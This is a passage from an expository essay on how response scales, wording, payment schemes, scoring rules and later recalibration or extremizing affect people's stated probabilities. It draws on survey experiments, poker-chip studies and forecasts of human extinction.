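Some of the drop could come from the layout. On the 600-pixel magnifier described earlier, where the first quarter of the line covers 0 to 1%, a mark 30% of the way along stands for 7.6%. A patient who thinks of a stroke as "fairly unlikely" and marks the line by feel will record a much lower number than on an even line. Alternatively, the enlarged section may make people think tiny probabilities are normal answers. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but under either one, the scale changes the answers people give.

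The students who knew the size of the risk could find the number on the line. This may also be why the magnifier didn't affect judgements about colds in the earlier study, since most people know roughly how often they catch one. So the premise seems to hold for people who already have a number in mind, but to fail for people who work out their answer while looking at the scale, as many respondents to risk perception surveys do.

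### Fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100

A visual scale could also help people who would otherwise fall back on 50%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, asked a nationally representative Dutch sample about their chances of dying, getting the flu and having other health problems. They randomly assigned people to type a percentage, mark an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 100%, or mark the same scale with the help of a magnifier that appeared after they clicked on it.

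People gave fewer answers of 0, 50% and 100% when they used a line than when they typed their answers, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. This happened on the plain line as well as the one with extra room near 0, so the extra room can't be the main reason. Respondents also rated the plain line highest.

Fewer round answers don't necessarily mean more information, because people can miss a round number on a line by accident. So Bruine de Bruin and Carman also checked whether people's answers were correlated with their health and health behaviour. They were on all three scales, and where the scales differed, the correlations were slightly stronger for the two lines than for typing. This suggests that not all of the extra variety was error. But a correlation doesn't depend on the general level of the answers, so it can't show whether 1% is more accurate than 3%.

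*Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination* compared several ways of asking people in Hong Kong how likely they were to catch the flu, based on how well their answers predicted whether they later got vaccinated. Answers on a two-point scale had a correlation of 0.13 with vaccination. The finer scales all did better and differed little from each other, with correlations of 0.28 or 0.29.

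Questions about feeling at risk predicted vaccination at least as well, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.31. But vaccination is a choice, so a scale that predicts it well could be measuring decision weights as well as beliefs.

### Scales tested against known answers

Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, compared five response formats: two rating scales, a line to mark, and two ways of giving a number. They created events with known probabilities so that they could check how accurate the answers were. Some people saw the events one at a time and had to judge how often they happened. Others saw a pictograph, a chart that showed all the cases together.

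Haase and colleagues scored the formats on sensitivity, the correlation between people's answers and the true probabilities, and on accuracy, the typical distance between them (the root mean square error). A format can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose three events have true chances of 1%, 2% and 3%. Someone who answers 2%, 4% and 6% has perfect sensitivity but a typical error of 2.2 points, while someone who answers 2% every time has no sensitivity but a typical error of only 0.8 points.

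The numeric formats generally did best. People also did better with low probabilities than with moderate ones, mainly when they had seen the events one at a time. This fits with people estimating from remembered cases, because such estimates vary most around 50%. When people saw pictographs instead, every response format did better and the gap between low and moderate probabilities narrowed. Part of the error that seems to come from a scale therefore comes from people's imprecise knowledge of the probabilities.

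In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and de Haan (2022) showed 372 online workers a bar chart of a probability distribution and paid them to copy it. Each worker used one of four interfaces: a curve to draw by clicking and dragging, a slider for each bar, a number box for each bar, or a bell-shaped curve with three handles, modelled on the one at Metaculus. The workers had no beliefs to form, so any error came from the interface, the time limit or carelessness.

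Drawing the curve was the fastest and most accurate method. Workers who used it earned $2.92 on average, compared with $2.17 to $2.35 for the other three groups. Workers who typed numbers earned the least on average. The apparent conflict with Haase and colleagues may be due to the task, since these workers had to fill in up to 30 boxes in 45 seconds, or sometimes 15, whereas someone reporting a single probability types only one number.

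Crosetto and de Haan then asked the same people to predict the highest temperature in New York City on 4 July 2022 and on the same day in 2042. This time the interface made little difference, and predictions for 2022 averaged about 2°F too high whichever one people used. A better interface had helped people copy a distribution they could see, but it did not help them predict the weather. The result also suggests that an interface influences people less when the subject is familiar, although a summer temperature is much easier to picture than a chance of 1 in 100,000.

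### Answering in odds

The best evidence for a log-odds scale comes from experiments with bags of poker chips at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. In one version, 70% of the chips in one bag were red and 30% blue, and the other bag had the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew chips from it, and after each draw the participant said how likely it was to be each bag. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the correct answer. If d more red chips than blue have come out, the odds that it is the mostly red bag are:

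(7/3)^d to 1

In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that participants changed their answers less than they should have under Bayes's theorem, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. The participants' answers came closest to the theorem when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale.

*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a similar comparison by Mary Ann Swain and Ward Edwards. They randomly assigned 15 male students to three groups of five. The first group divided 100 washers between two pegs, so their two probabilities always added up to 100%. The second stated odds aloud. The third moved a pointer along a scale marked with odds at logarithmic intervals.

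Swain and Edwards described each student's caution with a single number, k. A student with k = 1 follows Bayes's theorem, and one with k = 0.5 moves half as far in log odds as the evidence justifies. The last column of this table shows the answer implied by each group's median k when four more red chips than blue have been drawn. The correct odds are then about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

| Way of answering | Range of k | Median k | Answer when 97% is correct |
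|---|---|---|---|
| 100 washers on two pegs | 0.15 to 0.31 | 0.23 | 68% |
| Spoken odds | 0.21 to 0.60 | 0.32 | 75% |
| Pointer on a logarithmic scale | 0.17 to 0.76 | 0.31 | 74% |

Swain and Edwards also fitted one line to each group's answers. On that measure, the logarithmic scale did slightly better than spoken odds (k = 0.35 compared with 0.31), but the medians don't show this advantage. With only five students in each group, a small difference between two ways of giving odds means very little. The larger gain seems to come from using odds at all, and the scale's logarithmic spacing may have added nothing.

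The two researchers suggest that people are cautious when they answer in probabilities because the scale stops at 1. A student who has put 90 washers on one peg has only 10 left for all the evidence still to come, while odds can keep rising. But students who answered in odds were still much too cautious, so the limit can't be the main cause of conservatism. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, later pursued the idea that conservatism comes from how people respond.

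The odds formats also caused a new mistake. In a second session, the bags held 60% of one colour and 40% of the other. Three of the five students who spoke their odds, and four of the five who used the pointer, gave as their odds the ratio of red chips to blue chips drawn so far. After 12 red chips and 8 blue, for example, that ratio is 3 to 2, but the correct odds are about 5 to 1. Swain and Edwards left this session out of their analysis.

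*An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments* compared numerical probabilities, pie diagrams and odds, and found that people gave reliable answers with all three, so the difficulty with odds doesn't seem to be inconsistency. Reliable answers can still be wrong, though, as they were for the students with the poker chips.

The poker-chip experiments had a correct answer, and students came closer to it when they answered in odds. But their answers were too moderate, so any format that moved them closer to 0 or 1 would have looked like an improvement. The national security officials in Friedman's study were overconfident, so the same shift would have made their answers worse.

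### "1 in X" and human extinction

The format of a number also affects how large it seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting risks, reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less risky than the same chance written with larger numbers, such as "5 in 100". The review advises against comparing risks in the form "1 in x" when x differs, but notes that frequencies can be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

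These findings concern how people read probabilities, but they also suggest how people might state them. If "1 in 20" feels riskier than 5%, someone with a given level of worry should pick a smaller probability when answering in the form "1 in X". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of how people in Scotland interpret avalanche warnings, provides a hint of this. Some average answers were lower when people gave a number of slopes or days out of 100 than when they gave a percentage chance. The researchers also mention that their slider accepted only whole numbers and that stopping a slider close to 1 may be hard, especially on a phone.

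A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute produced a far larger difference. In a 2022 tournament run by the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates from the general public some of the same questions.

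The institute then went back to the graduates with a different method. It showed them about ten examples of events with known chances, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". These are the median answers:

| Group | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
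|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts in the tournament | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, with examples and "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

With the second method, the public's estimate of the probability of human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, and its estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The typical respondent using that method thought human extinction this century was less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

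The second survey also added the examples, so this result can't be attributed to the "1 in X" format alone. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that the examples might help. But when the institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

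Karger suggests that people who gave those answers may be very poor at judging small probabilities, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they are trying to say the risk is very low, "the lowest number you have" is closer to a verbal description than a numerical estimate, and the number recorded depends on the lowest option the researcher listed. The same could be true of an answer of 1% on a slider marked in whole percentages.

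Researchers could separate the effect of the format from that of the examples by using four groups. Two groups would see the list of examples, one in percentages (with lightning at 0.0003%) and the other in the form "1 in X". The other two would each get one of these formats without the list. Using new respondents for each version would also help, since people who get the same question twice may assume their first answer was wrong.

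The change affected the order of the answers much less than their size. In the first survey, the public's median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 40% of its median for extinction from any cause. In the second, it was 50%. So the respondents may have had a fairly stable idea of how the two risks compare, but almost no idea what probability to give either.

Nobody knows the true chance of human extinction, so the lower answers can't be judged more accurate. The public's answers also don't show how much the format would affect people who know the subject. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, guessed that the tournament's participants were less affected, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. By the time of Karger's interview, the institute had not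 repeated the test on either group. Even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public would change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

### Partition dependence

A scale can shift answers partly because people who know little tend to spread probability evenly over the options in front of them. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. They suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and adjust it too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the bias with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

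The wording of a question alone can change which possibilities people consider. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week brings to mind two possibilities, yes and no. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday brings to mind seven, one for each day. In experiments on questions like these that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published in 2003, 19% of people gave the even split over the whole set (1/7 in this example) when asked with the first kind of wording, and 49% did when asked with the second.

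The effect also occurs when people have some relevant information. In another of the 2003 experiments, people read part of a recommendation letter before judging a job applicant's chances, and the median answer was 40% with one wording and 23% with the other. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the judgements, including those about the applicant, and no consistent effect when people chose between bets instead of stating a probability.

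Enke and Graeber's mixture formula can describe this too, if the default is an even split over n options:

answer = λ × belief + (1 − λ) × 1/n

Suppose someone believes an event has a 1% chance, and λ is 0.9. If the question brings to mind two options, the answer is 0.9% + 5%, or 5.9%. If the question lists ten, the answer is 0.9% + 1%, or 1.9%. The first answer is about three times the second because of the number of options, even though the person's belief and the response scale are the same.

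*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind to look for ways to reduce the bias. One way, which follows from the formula, is to ask for the chance of falling below each end of a range and subtract one answer from the other. Suppose the same person thinks there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be below 20 degrees and a 40% chance that it will be below 25. Both questions have two options, so the answers are 32% and 41%. The subtraction removes the even split and leaves 9% for the range in between, close to the 10% the person believes. Asking about that range directly, as one of three options, would have given 12.3%.

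Fox and Clemen found that people judging the probabilities of a list of events lean toward giving each event an equal share. The options on a response scale could bias answers in a similar way, though Fox and Clemen studied lists of events, not lists of probabilities. Suppose a survey offers five answers: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%. A respondent who has no idea of the probability and picks the middle option will record 1% to 10%. If the five bands were equal, the same respondent would record 40% to 60%. Adding options for small probabilities would then lower the average answer even if nobody used them to distinguish between small probabilities.

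### The pull of the middle and of other marks

People may also choose answers near the middle because the scale is hard to use. Jiang and Zhou suggest that a slider with 100 possible answers can overwhelm people, and that this could explain why stated beliefs often cluster towards the centre. In their experiments, people did better on real-life tasks with an alternative called the dynamic binary method. If this explanation is right, finer steps on a slider could make the clustering worse.

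Researchers sometimes accept a slider's pull towards its starting point because it doesn't affect their question. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, people showed how large a risk felt to them on a slider whose marker started in the centre. The researchers thought this might draw answers towards the centre but didn't expect it to interfere with their analysis. That is reasonable when comparing groups who all use the same slider, but not when trying to find out whether a respondent believes a risk is 1% or 5%.

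Marks that people have already made can influence the next one. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes specialists in oesophageal cancer marking several related probabilities on one line, labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. They seemed to space their marks to look pleasing. If three complications have chances of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, neatly spaced marks would greatly exaggerate the differences on a linear scale, but would happen to be about right on a log-odds scale.

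Those specialists also had trouble with the alternatives. When asked to imagine 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics, they found it very hard because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands. Choices between lotteries didn't work well either, because they often found the situations too rare or too unethical to imagine.

### Rare events with known frequencies

To tell whether a lower answer is also more accurate, researchers need rare events whose frequency they know. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) sets out two tests for skilled forecasters. The first checks whether their answers contradict each other, for example by giving human extinction a chance of 1 in a million but extinction caused by AI a chance of 1 in 1,000. The second checks how accurate their answers are in simulated worlds, where researchers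 can work out the true chance.

The institute was also considering questions about whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. These comparisons may suit people who can rank risks but not put numbers on them. A reader of the plan suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing the range. This would avoid fitting all probabilities onto one line, but the initial list of ranges would itself be a partition.

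In September 2024, Karger described an experiment on these methods, led by Pavel Atanasov. It included events with roughly known frequencies, and Karger used deaths from lightning and falling fridges to illustrate how such a test could work. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part, so Karger didn't know whether the differences would last. Karger hoped that the best method for such events would also be the best for risks like human extinction. That is a large step, because deaths from lightning happen every year and people can learn roughly how common they are.

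If people overestimate the probability of every event in a test, any scale that lowers their answers will appear to improve accuracy. A fair test would include rare events that people underestimate, and more common events, such as the strokes that Gurmankin and colleagues asked their patients about, so that an accurate scale would have to raise some answers and lower others.

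## Scoring, limits and later correction

Whether extra room near 0 and 1 is worth having depends partly on how much an error there costs. A scoring rule puts a number on this by comparing a stated probability with what then happened and giving the forecaster a penalty. (Some sites reverse the sign, so that higher scores are better.)

Under the Brier score, also called the quadratic score, someone who reports a probability r gets a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score uses only the probability the person gave to what happened, so the penalty is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. For a forecast of 90%, the Brier penalty is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The logarithmic penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, respectively.

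Both rules are proper, meaning that people get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Many simple rules aren't proper. If the score is the probability given to the actual outcome, the best strategy is always to answer 0 or 100%, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Someone who believes an outcome is 80% likely would score 0.68 on average by answering 80% and 0.80 by answering 100%.

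### The cost of a one-point error

If the true chance is p, the average Brier penalty for reporting r is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster pays the first term, p(1 − p), so the cost of the error is (r − p)², wherever on the scale it occurs. Under the logarithmic rule, the cost of the error is:

p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)] ≈ (r − p)² / [2p(1 − p)]

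MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes both costs as half the squared error multiplied by a penalty, which is 2 for the Brier rule and 1/[p(1 − p)] for the logarithmic rule. The second penalty grows without limit towards 0 and 1. This table gives the exact cost of an answer that is one percentage point too high:

| True chance | Report | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
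| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0077 |

(The approximation works only for errors that are small compared with p and 1 − p. For a report of 2% when the truth is 1%, it gives 0.0051 instead of 0.0031.)

Betting gives the logarithmic costs a concrete meaning. Suppose a bookmaker thinks an event has a 2% chance and offers fair odds on both sides, but a bettor knows the chance is 1%. To make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the bettor puts 1% of it on the event and 99% against. The money grows by about 1% each time the event does not happen and halves each time it does. On average, its logarithm rises by 0.0031 per bet, which is exactly the cost of the bookmaker's error. After 1,000 such bets, a typical bettor would have about 23 times the original sum. If the bookmaker instead said 51%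 when the true chance was 50%, the bettor would have only about 1.2 times the original sum.

Most forecasts aren't used this way, so the logarithmic rule isn't automatically the right one. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, offer a more general way to choose by showing that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of the losses from yes-or-no decisions. A town might evacuate if the chance of an eruption is above 1%, while a family might cancel a picnic if the chance of rain is above 50%. An error does harm only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. The Brier rule gives every threshold equal weight. The logarithmic rule gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, so it suits forecasts that people use to decide about rare disasters.

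### Spacing that matches a score

These costs imply a spacing for the slider. On a line of length L with slope g′(p), a slip of one pixel changes the answer by 1/[L × g′(p)]. Putting this in place of r − p gives the cost of the slip:

Brier: 1 / [L² × g′(p)²]

Logarithmic: 1 / [2L² × p(1 − p) × g′(p)²]

The Brier loss from a slip is the same everywhere on the slider if the slope is constant, as it is on an even slider. The logarithmic loss is the same everywhere if the slope is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives the arcsine slider. The next table shows the logarithmic loss from a 15-pixel slip to the right on the 600-pixel sliders described earlier, for someone who meant to give the true probability.

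| True chance | Even | Arcsine | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0128 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0059 |
| 50% | 0.0013 | 0.0031 | 0.0148 |

On the even slider, the penalty for the slip is ten times as large at 1% as at 50%. On the log-odds slider, it is instead about 20 times as large at 50% as at 1%. The log-odds slider gives the ends more room than either scoring rule justifies. Its spacing would suit a rule that penalized a small error at 1% about 640 times as heavily as the same error at 50%, compared with 25 times under the logarithmic rule.

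A log-odds slider makes more sense when people care about ratios between tiny risks. If an accident at a plant requires three independent safeguards to fail, engineers multiply their failure rates to get the risk of an accident. Doubling any one rate doubles that risk, whether the rate rises from 1% to 2% or from 0.01% to 0.02%. On a log-odds slider, a slip of a given length changes any small risk by about the same factor.

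Other proper scoring rules lead to different sliders. MacKay describes the spherical score, which penalizes errors most in the middle of the scale and would therefore give the middle more room. For earthquakes, he suggests a rule that gives the forecaster a score of 1 − r, plus ln r (a negative number) if an earthquake happens. An error then lowers the expected score by about (r − p)²/(2p), which is large near 0 but not near 1. The matching slider places each probability at its square root, so 1% is a tenth of the way along and only the bottom of the scale gets extra room.

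All of this applies only to accidental errors in marking the scale. If someone answers 2% because they believe 2%, and the true probability is 1%, changing the scale's spacing will not remove the error.

### Reports of 0 and 100%

Under the logarithmic rule, a person who reports 0 for something that happens, or 1 for something that doesn't, gets an infinite penalty, and their average penalty stays infinite however good their other forecasts are. The Brier penalty for either mistake is 1. MacKay notes that an infinite penalty can be realistic, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. Statisticians call the advice never to report exactly 0 or 1 Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

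Metaculus, which bases its scores on the logarithmic rule, enforces a version of this advice. On yes-or-no questions, it accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, whether people use the slider or type a number. Its Baseline score, which gives 0 points for a forecast of 50%, therefore ranges from −897 to +99.9, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. One wrong forecast of 99.9% loses about as many points as nine correct ones earn.

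The same page warns forecasters about going from 99% to 99.9%, which improves the logarithmic score by 0.009 if they are right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The change improves the score on average only if the chance of being wrong is below about 1 in 255.

The limit matters more to people who use the forecasts than to people who compete on scores. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a one-in-a-million chance must enter 0.1%, which adds only about 0.001 to the average logarithmic penalty. But a reader who sees 0.1% can't tell whether the forecaster meant one in a thousand or one in a million.

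The Brier rule needs no limit, but it gives forecasters little reason to be precise near the ends. *Scoring Rules*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, lists Good Judgment Open as a site that compares people's Brier scores with the community's. ForecastBench, the benchmark for AI forecasts that Kučinskas and his co-authors work on, also ranks forecasters by a measure derived from the Brier score. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the average Brier penalty. A forecaster could make this error on every question about a rare event with little effect on their ranking.

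### When payment distorts the answer

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if people want the best average score. MacKay ran into this problem in a football prediction contest at the University of York. If only the winner gets a prize, someone in second place near the end has a reason to report 100% instead of an honest 55% and hope to get lucky. MacKay, who was leading the first contest with a few games to go, switched to more cautious forecasts to protect the lead. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that on sites that rank people against one another, a forecaster could open puppet accounts that make bad forecasts.

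Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score. It calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

Payment can also distort answers when nobody is competing. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized scoring rule. Many economists use this rule because it pays with a chance of winning a fixed prize, so risk aversion about money shouldn't affect the answer. Students in Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, and reported that chance on a slider. A student who reported q had a chance of winning 8 dollars equal to 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

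A student who reports q instead of the true p lowers their chance of winning by (q − p)², averaged over the two urns. This is the same penalty as under the Brier score, and it is small. A student who is off by ten percentage points loses one percentage point of the chance of winning, worth 8 cents.

The researchers told all the students that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning, but showed only some of them the exact payoffs. Every student had just read the correct answer, yet those who saw the payoffs gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the wrong answers from students who saw the payoffs tended to shift towards 50%.

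This is because a report of 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer picks, and some students wrote that they liked this. In another test, Danz and his co-authors removed the question about probability and had people choose between the pairs of winning chances. Most people still didn't pick the best pair, and their choices again tended towards the middle. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards 50%, but many answers were still wrong.

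Danz and colleagues estimated that this distortion moved answers about 29% of the way to 50% when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. They point out that someone who believes an event is 99% likely can report 89% and raise the chance of winning if the event doesn't happen from 2% to 21%, while barely lowering it if the event does. But the stated chances in the experiment ran only from 20% to 80%, so the data don't show how strong the pull is at 1% or 99%. It may disappear at the endpoints, since 84.5% of answers were correctly 0 or 100% when the evidence showed for certain which urn it was.

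*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the middle, but it reanalyses the original data instead of testing new people. Danz and his co-authors also found more wrong answers when they explained the payoffs of the ordinary quadratic rule (39.2% compared with 25.6%). Simply asking people may sometimes work as well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* compares complicated payment rules with unpaid questions, and the rules' theoretical advantages didn't always produce better data.

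### Correcting answers with past results

A researcher with a record of past forecasts can leave the scale alone and correct the answers afterwards. The usual method is to fit a straight line in log odds, where r is the reported probability and c the corrected one:

ln[c/(1 − c)] = a + b × ln[r/(1 − r)]

Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that would have given the past forecasts the best logarithmic score. If a is 0, a b below 1 moves answers towards 50%, and a b above 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%.

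Suppose an inspector estimates the chance that each of 800 machines will break down within a year. The inspector says 2% for half of them and 20% for the rest. Of the first 400 machines, 20 break down (5%), and of the others, 100 do (25%). In log odds, the reports are −3.892 and −1.386, and the actual rates are −2.944 and −1.099. The slope of the line through these points is:

b = (2.944 − 1.099) / (3.892 − 1.386) = 0.74

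The intercept, a, is −0.08. If the inspector gives a new machine a 5% chance of breaking down, the corrected log odds are −0.08 + 0.74 × (−2.944) = −2.26, a probability of about 9.5%.

The correction lowers the inspector's average Brier penalty on the 800 machines from 0.1192 to 0.1175. If a coarse scale had recorded the same answer for every machine, no later correction could separate the two groups. Even a perfect correction to 15%, the overall breakdown rate, would leave the penalty at 0.1275. In this example, merging the groups adds about six times as much to the penalty as getting their numbers wrong.

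Correction is much less reliable with little data. If the inspector had given only 100 machines a 2% chance of breaking down, and their true breakdown rate was 5%, the number of breakdowns could easily be 2 or 9 instead of 5. With the other group unchanged, the fitted line would turn a new report of 0.1% into 0.07% if there were 2 breakdowns and 2.2% if there were 9. This is partly because 0.1% lies far outside the range of the past reports, so the correction assumes the line stays straight where nobody has checked it. Checking it would take thousands of machines, because an event with a 0.1% chance happens on average only once in 1,000 cases.

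The formula also cannot correct answers of exactly 0, because their log odds are infinite and it turns them back into 0. The researcher could first replace each 0 with a small number, but the result depends largely on the number chosen. With the inspector's original line, replacing 0 with 0.5% gives 1.8%, and replacing it with 0.1% gives 0.55%. If one person rounded 0.4% down to 0 and another rounded down 0.01%, the correction will treat their answers identically.

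Even a site with many forecasts may gain little from correcting them later. Metaculus used to publish a prediction from a model that calibrated and weighted each forecaster. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the site's ordinary community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site retired the model in November 2024. A comment on *exploring metaculus community predictions* gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127 across all questions, a slightly larger gap. These small gaps don't rule out a real improvement near 0 and 1, because improvements there barely change the Brier score.

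### Making pooled forecasts more extreme

Averaging several people's forecasts creates an error of its own. Suppose five people judge a risk whose true chance is 1%, and they answer 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Their errors are balanced in log odds, but the average answer is 1.7%, because answers can be further above 1% than below it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives this effect near the ends of the scale as one reason to push averages back towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. The paper adds that the median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does the average of the log odds. In this example both give 1%.

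Forecasters may also have different information. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each sees a different piece of evidence that triples the odds. Both say 75%, so their average is also 75%. Someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%. Squaring the pooled odds of 3 to 1 gives the same answer.

For rare events, the same procedure can produce forecasts that are far off. If both people start at 1% instead, and each sees evidence that doubles the odds, both will say about 2%, and someone with all the evidence would say 3.9%. Squaring the pooled odds gives 0.04%, almost a hundred times too low, because the formula pushes the forecast towards the nearest end of the scale even though the evidence raised the probability. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that, strictly, extremizing should move a forecast away from the prior probability, the one people would have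 given without the evidence. Here that means moving up from 1%, but with one-off events it is often unclear what the prior probability should be.

How far to move forecasts towards 0 or 1 is also uncertain. Satopää (2014) describes a method that uses logistic regression to extremize the average log odds. Like recalibration, it requires past results. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the choice of factor gives researchers an extra degree of freedom, so a factor that worked on one set of questions may not suit another. Sometimes the best correction is to move forecasts towards the middle instead, a possibility that *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines. The overconfident national security officials in Friedman's study, for example, needed this correction.
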